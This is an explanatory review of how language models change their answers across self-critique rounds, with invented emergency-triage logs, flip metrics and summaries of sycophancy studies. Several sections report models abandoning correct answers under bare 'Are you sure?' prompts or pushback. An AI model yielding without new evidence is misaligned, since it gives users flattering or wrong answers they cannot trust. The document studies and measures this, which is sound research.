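# Erratic changes of decision when language models reflect on their own answers, and which guardrails steady them

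## What a self-reflection loop is and how its decisions go astray

In a self-reflection loop, a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to reply to the text it receives) answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it, then repeats the last two steps until a stopping rule ends the process. Each pass of critique and revision is called a round. Developers use these loops for prose, code and mathematics, and for decisions with a fixed set of options, such as marking an essay or sorting incoming cases. They hope the model will catch what it missed the first time.

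Sometimes it does, but the answer can also change for no visible reason. It may switch to a very different option, return to one that the instructions had ruled out, or shift gradually in one direction over many rounds. People who run these loops therefore add guardrails, which are constraints on revision placed in the instruction, in the set of options or in a rule outside the model.

A flip is any change in the final answer from one round to the next. A harmful flip turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse. A model can also swap one wrong answer for another, which leaves its score unchanged.

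### The loop step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down as a short algorithm. The model first receives the task, x, with an instruction to answer it, and writes a first answer, y₀. A second call to the same model supplies the task, the latest answer and a new instruction, which asks for a critique. The critique should point to a particular phrase or line and propose a particular change to it. A program then checks the stopping rule. If the loop goes on, a third instruction asks for a revision:

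y₍t+1₎ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ f₀ ‖ … ‖ y₍t₎ ‖ f₍t₎)

Here M is the model, p is the revision instruction, y stands for the successive answers, f stands for the critiques, and ‖ joins texts end to end.

That formula ends with a long history because the model keeps nothing between calls and knows about earlier rounds only from the text it receives. Madaan and colleagues included the whole history in the revision step so that the model could learn from past mistakes and avoid repeating them. Their critique step uses only the task and the latest answer, so a critique can recommend something that the model tried and dropped two rounds earlier.

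Other designs carry less text from one pass to the next. In the two-pass test in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), the second pass uses only the original task and one earlier answer. Some designs also skip the written critique and revise the answer directly, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls direct refinement. Readers need to know which text a loop carries forward to interpret its results, since a model has no basis for avoiding an earlier answer that is missing from its prompt.

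The stopping rule can be a fixed number of rounds, a signal in the critique that no more work is needed, or the result of an outside test. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and normally took the last revision as the output. That convention is harmless if answers improve or settle, but if they keep changing without improving, the output depends on when the loop happens to stop.

### Intrinsic self-correction, external feedback and two neighbours

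In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new evidence, tool results or any hint about whether the answer was right. External feedback is information from outside the model's own text, such as a failed software test, a retrieved document or a person's correction. Experimenters can easily introduce external feedback by accident. For example, if they check each answer against an answer key and start another round only for the wrong ones, the key determines which answers are revised, even if the prompt never mentions it. The model then never gets the chance to revise a correct answer.

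Models also do much of their checking within a single response. Many current models reason at length before giving a final answer, and this reasoning often contains a candidate answer that the model then reconsiders. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate with the final answer in such responses and found that the text after the first candidate took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced models to answer at successive points in their reasoning and found about three short-lived switches per reasoning trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. These switches do not count as flips between rounds, because the model had not yet issued an answer, and a loop may contain dozens of them and still return the same decision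 every time.

The other related problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give way to a user. No user pushes back in a self-reflection loop, but an instruction to doubt an answer can resemble a user's challenge. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, compared with 15% to 34% when the user insisted on something false. The lower range is probably the better guide to a loop, because the critique instruction usually doesn't suggest a different answer.

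A model's score when a user states an opposing opinion also doesn't predict its score when the user merely questions its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without a single line of pushback, using short moral vignettes and eleven frontier models, and counted how many more verdicts changed when the line was present. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the increase was 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. A low sycophancy score based on stated opinions is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay steady when a loop asks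 it to reconsider.

### Origins and early doubts

Two papers published in March 2023 made the practice popular. One of them, *Self-Refine*, reported gains averaging about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, without any extra training. The gains varied widely by task. For GPT-4, preference scores on dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the poor result in mathematics to the critique, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Dialogue replies can also improve in many ways at once, and raters reward fuller, livelier ones. A decision with one right answer can't improve in this way, and a triage grade or a diagnosis looks much more like a mathematics problem than a dialogue reply.

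*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The next attempt starts with that note in the prompt, and the loop keeps only the last one to three notes. With GPT-4, the loop raised the success rate on a standard set of Python programming problems from 80% to 91%.

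The evaluator did much of the work. In the programming tasks the model wrote its own tests, but a computer ran them and reported the results. Shinn and colleagues then took the pieces apart on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no loop | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

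Without tests, the agent could not determine when its program was already correct, and it kept making harmful edits. A difference of eight points on 50 problems is only four problems, so the table is weak evidence of the effect's size, but it is consistent with the complaint that critics soon made.

That complaint concerned the signal used to stop the loop. On multi-step trivia questions, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the reference answer and sent only the failures back for another try. Correct answers never re-entered the loop, so a harmful flip could not happen. Kamoi and colleagues class this test as unrealistic, because anyone who has the reference answers doesn't need the model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which coined the term "intrinsic self-correction", had already shown that such gains on reasoning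 tasks disappeared without the reference answers.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They did find that self-correction worked where outside feedback was reliable or the task suited self-checking. The models in those studies are now old, but Tao and colleagues gave newer ones a second pass with no added information, and none improved consistently across three tasks. Human annotators did improve consistently under the same conditions.

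### Three ways for a decision to go astray

Three invented logs of one case make the failures easier to tell apart. A model reads a nurse's note about a patient in an emergency department and grades the patient's urgency from 1 (immediate) to 5 (can wait). After the first grade, it goes through four rounds of reflection, so each log holds five answers. The note never changes, and every prompt contains all the earlier grades and critiques.

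| Log | Grades | What each round asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 4, 4, 1, 5, 2 | Review the grade and revise it if necessary |
| Repeat | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | Give a grade not yet given |
| Drift | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | Review the grade and revise it if necessary |

A **jump** is a flip to an option far from the previous one, on a scale or in a set of categories. In the jump log, the first round leaves the grade at 4, and the next three rounds change it by three grades, four grades and three again. If the loop had stopped after the second round, the patient would have gone straight to a doctor; if it had stopped after the third, the patient would have gone to the back of the queue. How large a change counts as a jump depends on what the grades trigger, and whoever runs the loop should decide this before looking at the logs. Where categories have no natural order, distance has to be judged by the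 consequences of the change. Switching from discharge to surgery is therefore a jump, unlike swapping one discharge leaflet for another.

A **repeat** is a return to an answer or error already given, although the instruction told the model to change it. In the repeat log, the model complies in the first round by changing its grade from 3 to 2. Only 1, 4 and 5 are then unused, but the model returns to 3, then 2, then 3. No move is larger than one grade, so a check that looks only for large changes would miss these repeats. The definition includes the instruction because without it, the same sequence might reflect a patient on the border between two grades. The model also needs the carried text to avoid repeats, since with only its latest grade it would have no record of the earlier ones. A repeat is a failure to follow the instruction, but 3 may still have been the right grade.

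A **drift** is a series of changes in one direction without new evidence. The drift log contains two flips of one grade each, both towards greater urgency, with a pause after each. Neither flip would be worrying on its own. If the nurse had added a reading of falling blood pressure between rounds, the same five grades could be a sensible response to a worsening patient, so identifying drift requires a record of what the model knew at each point as well as the log of grades.

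*Instruct-of-Reflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "drift" differently, for a run that contains both right and wrong answers, in any order. By that definition, the jump log would be drift if the patient's true grade were 4, and the drift log would not be if the true grade were 1. The paper's results give a sense of how much the model matters. On school mathematics problems, in a loop that also fed back the results of running code, the paper classed 94.3% of GPT-4's iterations as stable and 89% of those of a small model, Llama 2 7B, as unstable. Both models are several generations old.

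Comparing only the first grade with the last would hide most of these patterns. The jump and drift logs both end two grades more urgent than they began, and the repeat log ends where it started. Even the full logs need to be compared with repeated grades given without reflection, since a model that chooses its words partly at random will give varied grades to the same note anyway.

### When changing the answer is right

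A model can be right to change its answer, and a single flip rate would not separate good changes from bad ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In unsupported yielding, a model gives up a correct answer under pushback that contains no new information. In rational updating, it corrects a wrong answer after someone supplies relevant evidence. Huang and Zhang saw a similar split in arithmetic, where one model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work.

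In intrinsic self-correction, a model can also correct a wrong answer without any evidence, a case that falls between those two definitions. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every multiple-choice answer, right or wrong. With room for a full reply, the small open model Qwen3-4B gave up 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Lee tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to bigger systems. But the same prompt, which gave no reason for doubt, produced both the new errors and the corrections, and a guardrail that forbade changes would have prevented both.

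Larger models, too, can be so firm that they reject useful corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared two of Anthropic's models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5 did much better at resisting users' suggestions, adopting them 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Sonnet 5 adopted them 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%, even though some of them would have corrected a mistake.

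Steadiness and accuracy are separate properties. *Who Flips?* (2026) put counterarguments to seven frontier models and found that they differed widely in how often they abandoned correct answers, even when their ordinary accuracy was similar. A model that is consistently wrong is harder to notice in practice. If the patient in the invented case needed a 2, a log of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 would contain no jump, no repeat and no drift, but a seriously ill person would be left in the waiting room.

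## How to measure whether decisions hold across rounds

Four basic measures of stability require only the log of answers. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of rounds. The mean size of change is the average distance between old and new answers in rounds with a flip. The share of returns is the fraction of flips that lead back to an answer from an earlier round. Net direction is the sum of the signed changes divided by the total distance moved. It is −1 when every change lowers the answer and +1 when every change raises it.

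For the three invented urgency logs, where 1 is the most urgent grade and 5 the least, the results are:

| Log | Grades | Flip rate | Mean size | Share of returns | Net direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 4, 4, 1, 5, 2 | 3 in 4 rounds | 3.3 | 0 of 3 | −0.2 |
| Repeat | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 4 in 4 rounds | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Drift | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 2 in 4 rounds | 1 | 0 of 2 | −1 |

In the jump log, the four rounds change the grade by 0, −3, +4 and −3. That makes three flips over a total distance of 10, or 3.3 per flip. The signed changes add up to −2, so the net direction is −2/10, or −0.2. The drift log also ends two grades lower than it began, but every change was downward, so its net direction is −1. Judged by flip rate alone, the repeat log would be the least stable of the three, although its changes are much smaller than those in the jump log.

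These figures depend on the number of grades in the scale. Two different grades picked at random from five are 2 grades apart on average, so a mean change of 3.3 grades is high. In the repeat log, a model that picked each new grade at random from the other four would have had only a 1 in 64 chance of making those three returns. With two options, however, every flip after the first is a return, so the share of returns adds no information beyond the flip rate. Returns also become hard to avoid in long loops, because a model that keeps changing its grade soon runs out of new ones.

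A single log is also weak evidence of drift. Two flips go in the same direction about half the time by chance, and the drift log starts at 5, where the grade can only fall. Many cases with different starting grades are better evidence. If cases that start at 2 tend to rise and cases that start at 4 tend to fall, the model is moving towards the middle of the scale. If nearly all the cases fall, it is drifting towards urgency.

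### Counting harmful and helpful flips

A loop can be unstable and still improve its answers, so the next step is to check a sample of cases against the correct answers. Each case then falls into one of four groups: kept correct, harmful flip, helpful flip or kept wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) sorted the answers of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) this way after one round of intrinsic self-correction.

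The harm rate, h, is the number of harmful flips divided by the number of answers that were correct before the round. The recovery rate, r, is the number of helpful flips divided by the number of answers that were wrong before the round.

Suppose a model answers N questions and gets a share A of them right at first. It then has A × N correct answers, and the round spoils h × A × N of them. It has (1 − A) × N wrong answers, and the round repairs r × (1 − A) × N. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives:

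change in accuracy = (1 − A) r − A h

Two of Zhang's rows show how much starting accuracy matters. One is for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The other is for the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Kept correct | 186 | 2,762 |
| Harmful flips | 44 | 159 |
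| Helpful flips | 381 | 122 |
| Kept wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Initial accuracy, A | 230 / 1,319 = 17.4% | 2,921 / 3,270 = 89.3% |
| Harm rate, h | 44 / 230 = 19.1% | 159 / 2,921 = 5.4% |
| Recovery rate, r | 381 / 1,089 = 35.0% | 122 / 349 = 35.0% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Break-even accuracy, r / (r + h) | 64.6% | 86.5% |

Both models corrected the same share of their mistakes, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. The round still had a worse effect on the larger model's accuracy, because that model started with more than eight correct answers for every wrong one. At the small model's rates, the round would have lowered the larger model's accuracy by 13.4 points.

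The last row of the table comes from the same formula. A round helps only if (1 − A) r is greater than A h, or equivalently when A is below r / (r + h). Accuracy in the arithmetic row started far below its break-even point of about 65%, while accuracy in the reading row started slightly above its break-even point of about 87%. This is why a loop that works well on a weak model can damage a strong one, even if the strong model handles each answer more carefully.

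We can't tell from the four groups how often one wrong answer replaced another. In the arithmetic row, 425 of the 1,319 answers changed between right and wrong, so the flip rate was at least 32%. It would have been 86% if all 708 answers that stayed wrong had also changed to a different wrong number. Yes/no tasks don't have this ambiguity because each question has only one wrong answer.

Zhang estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed counts and records how much the result varies. The 95% interval is 22.9 to 28.4 points for the arithmetic gain and 0.1 to 2.1 points for the reading loss, so the loss is only just distinguishable from no change. These intervals leave out variation from rerunning the models or rewording the prompt. Zhang had item-by-item records for only two settings, and neither of these rows is among them.

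Small tests measure recovery especially poorly when the model is accurate. With 100 questions and 89% accuracy, r would be estimated from only 11 wrong answers, and a true rate of 35% could be measured as anything from about 10% to 60%. Adding cases that the model gets wrong on the first attempt helps, as long as the analyst estimates h and r separately and then uses the real starting accuracy in the formula.

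### Accuracy over many rounds

If h and r stay the same from round to round, accuracy ends up at the break-even point. If accuracy is A before a round, it is A (1 − h) + (1 − A) r afterward. These are equal when A = r / (r + h). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − h − r.

If the rates in the arithmetic row stayed the same each round, accuracy would rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, 54.7%, 60.1% and 62.6% over four rounds, and eventually level off at about 65%. With the rates in the reading row, it would fall from 89.3% to 88.2%, 87.5%, 87.1% and 86.9%, and level off at about 87%. Only the first step in each series was measured, because Zhang ran a single round.

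Accuracy alone can't show whether decisions have settled, because it can stay flat while individual answers keep changing. At its long-run accuracy level, the arithmetic loop would still turn 12.4% of all answers from right to wrong in every round and another 12.4% from wrong to right, so about a quarter of the answers would switch each time. The corresponding figure for the reading loop is 9.4%.

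Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same rule and tested it. In the notation used here, their formula is:

accuracy after t rounds = L − (1 − h − r)ᵗ (L − A), where L = r / (r + h)

They call L an upper bound, but it is one only when the loop's accuracy starts below it. In one of their tests, Llama3-8B started above L on GSM8K, and repeatedly asking it "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy towards L.

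Yang and colleagues measured the rates in one round, used them to predict the whole curve, and compared it with five actual rounds in which the prompt asked the question again. They used eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and judged the fit by plotting the predicted and actual curves together. They also replaced the first answers to set initial accuracy at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Llama3-8B ended at the same accuracy each time, as the formula predicts. This test is stronger than comparing curves by eye because it checks that the starting point has no lasting effect.

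The formula also explains the inflated scores of loops that stop as soon as an answer matches the answer key. In such a loop, h is 0 and L is 100%, so any recovery rate above zero will eventually produce a perfect score, however poor the model's judgement. Yang and colleagues simulated such a loop and saw accuracy rise towards 100%.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) applied the same mathematics to repeated prompts to reconsider. It treated the process as a Markov chain with two states, "correct" and "incorrect", in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 2,985 multiple-choice mathematics problems, then repeated one follow-up prompt for nine more turns. The models replied with just a letter. The researchers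 estimated the probabilities of moving between states from 80% of the questions and tested their predictions on the rest.

| Model and follow-up prompt | First answer | Lowest in ten turns | Predicted long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, "Think again" | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, "Are you sure?" | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |
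| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "Think again" | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "You are wrong" | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

Every prompt lowered accuracy, but the size of the drop is less certain than it appears in the table. Using the lowest of ten fluctuating values exaggerates the decline, and He and colleagues reported no error bars. Both models are small by current standards and several generations old, and their replies left no room for working through the problems.

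The chain helps separate guessing from reasoning. A model that picks at random from five options each round has a harm rate of 4/5 and a recovery rate of 1/5, which gives a long-run accuracy of 20%. GPT-4.1-nano came close to that level after being told repeatedly "You are wrong". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the same model began at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points over the turns. He and colleagues found that random switching could also produce such a rise, so improvement from a very low base doesn't by itself show that reflection helped.

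The method also works for decisions without an answer key, if the analyst treats the first answer as the right one. "Accuracy" then means the share of cases in which the model has kept its first answer or returned to it. On opinion survey questions, He and colleagues predicted a long-run share of 84.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash under "Are you sure?" and 58.5% for a GPT-4.1 model. These figures are a fair measure of steadiness, but they don't measure the quality of the answers.

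### Testing whether the rates stay constant

Constant rates are most plausible when each prompt contains only the question and the latest answer. Nothing in the prompt then distinguishes round two from round five, so Yang and colleagues could reasonably assume that each question has its own fixed chances of harm and recovery. This argument doesn't apply to a loop that carries all earlier answers and critiques, because the prompt grows with each round.

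Fixed chances for each question still don't guarantee fixed rates for a whole set of questions. Suppose a model initially answers 200 questions correctly. On 100 of them it never changes a correct answer, but on the other 100 it has a 40% chance in each round of spoiling a correct answer and a 40% chance of repairing a wrong one. The first round spoils 40 answers, so h is 40 out of 200, or 20%. In the second round, only 60 questions in the second group still have correct answers. The model spoils 24 of these, out of 160 correct answers overall, so h falls to 15%. The model's chances on each question haven't changed, but the easily spoiled answers now make up a smaller share of the correct ones.

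Extrapolating from the first round increases the error. With a harm rate h of 20% and a recovery rate r of 40%, the formula predicts a long-run accuracy of 67%. The true figure is 75%, because the firm questions stay correct and half the shaky ones are correct at any time. A first-round harm rate can therefore make a long loop look worse than it is, and a first-round recovery rate that comes mostly from easy corrections can make it look better.

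The evidence for constant rates is thin. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant over the rounds, but they report that check only for Llama3-8B. Under the "Think again" prompt, the accuracy that He and colleagues predicted for the tenth turn was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.76 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The error for Gemini is more than a third of its largest drop under that prompt, 10.6 points.

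The prediction seems to fail more clearly for Gemini with "Are you sure?", where accuracy never fell below 36.4% although the predicted long-run value was 25.8%. Falling harm rates could explain the gap, but so could slow change. At constant rates of about 3% for harm and 1% for recovery, accuracy would fall about 5 points in nine follow-ups and take more than 60 rounds to come within a point of the long-run value. In either case, the long-run value is a poor guide to accuracy in a loop that stops after four rounds.

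A better check is to calculate h and r for each round and see whether they change. The analyst can also divide the currently correct answers into those that have always been correct and those that were wrong in an earlier round. In a two-state chain with the same rates for every question, both groups would have the same harm rate. If the second group flips more often, the loop contains a mix of stable and unstable cases, and one pair of rates won't describe both.

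### Comparing reflection with a fresh answer and a neutral question

These measures describe how often answers change, but reflection may not be the cause. The simplest comparison is a resampling baseline, in which the model answers the same question several times in separate conversations, without reflection. Suppose it grades one patient as 3 in 60% of fresh attempts, 2 in 30% and 4 in 10%. Two fresh grades then agree with a probability of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 and differ 54% of the time. Treating five fresh grades as if they were successive entries in a log also gives chance levels for mean size, returns and net direction.

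A few identical answers don't establish that a decision is stable. Five are compatible with a model that would choose differently up to 45% of the time. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers for each of their moral vignettes, and even 21 identical answers only limit that share to about 13%.

A fresh attempt also differs from a round of reflection in that the model can't see its earlier answer. A neutral follow-up controls for this by asking for the final answer again in the same conversation, without any criticism. The effect of the reflection instruction is the flip rate with that instruction minus the flip rate with the neutral question. Suppose fresh grades differ in 54% of cases, a neutral question changes 10% of grades, and a critique changes 40%. The critique has then added 30 percentage points of instability, even though its flip rate is below the 54% resampling baseline.

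Huang and Zhang built their study around this kind of control probe. Their control removed only the line of pushback and kept the request to settle the matter and state a final answer. For each question, they subtracted the share of changed answers in the control from the share under pressure, then averaged the differences. Their records contain about 762,000 replays.

Even without pressure, some models changed their answers far more often than others. In one set of tasks, they tracked a counter through many arithmetic steps and judged whether the result was above or below a threshold. On the longer problems, the control question alone changed up to 26% of the answers from Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. On the longest problems given to Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it changed no more than 1.1%, although fresh attempts would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. A raw flip rate of 30%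 under pressure would therefore mean that pressure had very little effect on Haiku 4.5 but a large effect on the other three.

In a weaker control, He et al. repeated 500 mathematics problems to Gemini 1.5 Flash nine times without asking it to reconsider, and accuracy moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%. This supports their view that the prompts to reconsider caused most of the decline. It doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same, because accuracy wouldn't change if as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

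Subtracting the control's flip rate can also mislead, so both rates belong in the results. In one test, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with either a bare verdict or a verdict with a number. In the control, the answer flipped 2.4% of the time with the number and 13.3% without it. Under a confident opposing opinion, it flipped 5.7 points more often with the number. Subtracting the control rates widened this gap to about 17 points, mostly because the answer was steadier in the control with the number.

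An average over many cases also hides where the flips occur. Huang and Zhang used the 21 fresh verdicts to measure how close each vignette was to a model's own dividing line. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on closely divided vignettes than on those with 21 identical verdicts. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 25.5 points overall but 91.7 points on the ten vignettes nearest its dividing line. Vignettes with unanimous verdicts still accounted for about half the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most, because there were so many of them. A loop that handles mainly borderline decisions could therefore be far less stable than it is on an ordinary test set.

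A test of a very steady model needs cases on which the model's fresh answers disagree. On the main set of vignettes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of 24,000 verdicts, and none in the control. Huang and Zhang then replayed the model's own less common verdicts on uncertain vignettes. When asked "Are you sure?" and allowed to reply freely, the model changed 8 of 44. The sample was too small to establish the size of the effect.

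Where a right answer exists, the control comparison should also count abandoned correct answers separately from abandoned wrong ones, to distinguish harm from recovery. In the arithmetic tasks, after subtracting the controls, a confident opposing opinion made Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51 points more often than correct ones. Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning correct answers 16.5 points more often.

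### Checking that the program read the answers correctly

Some apparent flips come from the program that extracts a final answer from the model's reply. Zhang had the model write either KEEP with its old answer or CHANGE with a new one. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, following the KEEP/CHANGE rule gave an accuracy of 37.1%, close to the initial 37.9%, but scoring the extracted new answers directly gave 0%. The program had failed to apply a change in 664 of 1,319 replies. A result like this reflects the answer format rather than a collapse in arithmetic.

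A scoring rule can also make a model look more stable than it is. The small model OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers both before and after revision, with no harmful or helpful flips. It explicitly chose KEEP in 869 cases, but in another 432 the program kept the old answer by default. About a third of the apparent decisions to keep an answer therefore came from the program's default, which can't be detected from a log that stores only the final answer.

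Limits on reasoning length can also affect flip counts. Zhang found 27 helpful and 31 harmful flips for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but 650 of its first attempts and 546 of its revisions had reached the limit before they finished reasoning. The program asked for a final answer anyway. The comparison therefore includes answers based on unfinished reasoning, and a higher limit might have produced different flips.

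Researchers also disagree about how to count replies that contain no readable answer. Zhang counts them as wrong, while Huang and Zhang leave them out. Suppose a round begins with 100 correct answers and ends with 85 correct, 5 wrong and 10 unreadable. The harm rate is 15% if the unreadable replies count as wrong and 5.6% if they are left out. It is safest to report the number of unreadable replies and calculate the result twice, first counting them all as wrong and then all as correct. Huang and Zhang did this for their main results on fixed answer formats.

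Unreadable replies may also differ from the rest. When Huang and Zhang doubled the length limit for 510 cut-off replies from Opus 5, they recovered 509, of which 319 were flips. Leaving those replies out would have made the model look steadier than it was.

Even a readable answer format can change the measurement. The 21.7-point effect of a mild challenge on Haiku 4.5 came from free replies and shrank to 4.2 points when the model had to answer yes or no. Pressure also made several models more likely to say "no", whether the question was if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. Huang and Zhang therefore asked both questions, since a model with a stable judgement should answer "yes" to exactly one of them. A yes/no triage loop can use the same check by asking in some runs whether the patient needs immediate care and in others whether the patient can safely wait.

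## Why a second look can act as a new draw or a pull towards a default

When a model revises its answer without new information, the result may be much like the answer it would have given if asked the question again. Tao and colleagues call this re-generation. They also describe distributional flattening, in which revised answers can move towards the model's usual range even when the case calls for something else. They found signs of both by giving models and people the same chance to revise.

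### The same second pass for models and people

In the first pass, each model or person saw only the task. In the second, they saw the task again with an earlier answer and a short explanation, and could keep the answer or change it. Tao and colleagues used five models from 2024 and early 2025, and 10 to 15 crowdworkers per dataset, with up to five answering each item.

One task was to assign each of 908 film reviews a rating from 1 to 10. Another, MalAlgoQA, had 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Each came with a chosen answer, which could be wrong, and the annotator had to pick which of four lines of reasoning best supported that answer. The third, TISER, had 250 questions about the timing of events, with free-form answers that a separate model marked.

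| Change from first to second pass | Film ratings | MalAlgoQA | TISER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |
| Human average | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |

These are relative changes, and positive numbers are improvements. For film ratings, they are changes in mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rating, which makes the losses look larger than they would on the rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error rose from 1.594 to 2.058, so its typical error grew from about 1.26 to 1.43 points.

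People also had more room to improve, because their average squared error in the first pass was 2.431, worse than any model's. But the three best annotators cut their error from 1.602, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, to 1.205. Higher initial error therefore doesn't explain the whole difference.

An appendix adds two newer models, tested only on MalAlgoQA. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. Neither model rated films, so we can't tell from these results whether newer models still lose accuracy when rating on a scale.

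The wording of the second prompt contributed to the loss of accuracy. The prompt attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator", even when the model was revising its own work, and asked the model to agree or disagree. Tao and colleagues reran the film ratings with a neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error. The models then revised far less often and lost less accuracy, but still lost some.

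### Separating a new draw from a pull

To test whether including the first answer mattered, Tao and colleagues ran the second pass ten times with that answer in the prompt and ten times without it. On MalAlgoQA, the two conditions gave statistically indistinguishable average accuracy for four of the five models. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse with its first answer in the prompt (80.9%) than without it (82.9%).

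On TISER, the same model scored 54.8% with its first answer in view and 53.0% with re-generation. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly over re-generation, but their table of test results lists this exception (p = 0.0018), which would remain significant after a strict correction for all 15 comparisons. The gain is only four or five questions, and all the runs used the same 250, so it may not hold on new ones.

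The film ratings don't fit the idea that a revision is a new draw, because a new draw would have left the error roughly unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's squared error was 1.592 in fresh attempts and 2.048 in revisions, and the other four models also did significantly worse when they revised.

Tao and colleagues suggest that models usually give ratings in a narrower range than the true ones, and that revision moves answers towards this narrower range. For example, a model might first give a 9 to a review that deserves a 10, then change it to an 8 after revising.

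Tao and colleagues' evidence for this pull is indirect. They converted the models' written reasoning into vectors (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together) and averaged several fresh responses to each question to estimate the model's default. For all five models, revised responses were closer to that average than first responses were, by 0.113 (GPT-4o) to 0.178 (DeepSeek-R1) in cosine distance. Human responses moved away from their average by 0.086. However, these figures come from MalAlgoQA, where accuracy barely changed, not from the film ratings that flattening is meant to explain. Tao and colleagues accept that anchoring on the earlier text or less random variation could also explain the worse ratings.

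### Finding errors and fixing them

Poor first answers might have given the models little to build on. Tao and colleagues tested this by having people and models revise each other's work, then subtracting the share of harmful revisions from the share of helpful ones. People rarely did net harm, even when they revised film ratings from models that had been more accurate than them. Models almost always made each other's ratings worse. They improved most human ratings, but those had started further from the truth, so a pull towards the models' usual ratings would have helped anyway.

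Models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones on MalAlgoQA, but only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often on film ratings. Tao and colleagues interpret the higher ratios as evidence that models can detect their errors in multiple-choice mathematics.

Random variation can produce equally high ratios, though. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and picks at random between the right answer and one wrong answer on the other 10. It will get about 95 right. On average, a fresh attempt would change half of the five wrong answers but only 2.6% of the correct ones. That is a ratio of 19, yet accuracy would stay at about 95%. The ratio in revisions is evidence of error detection only if it is higher than the ratio in fresh attempts.

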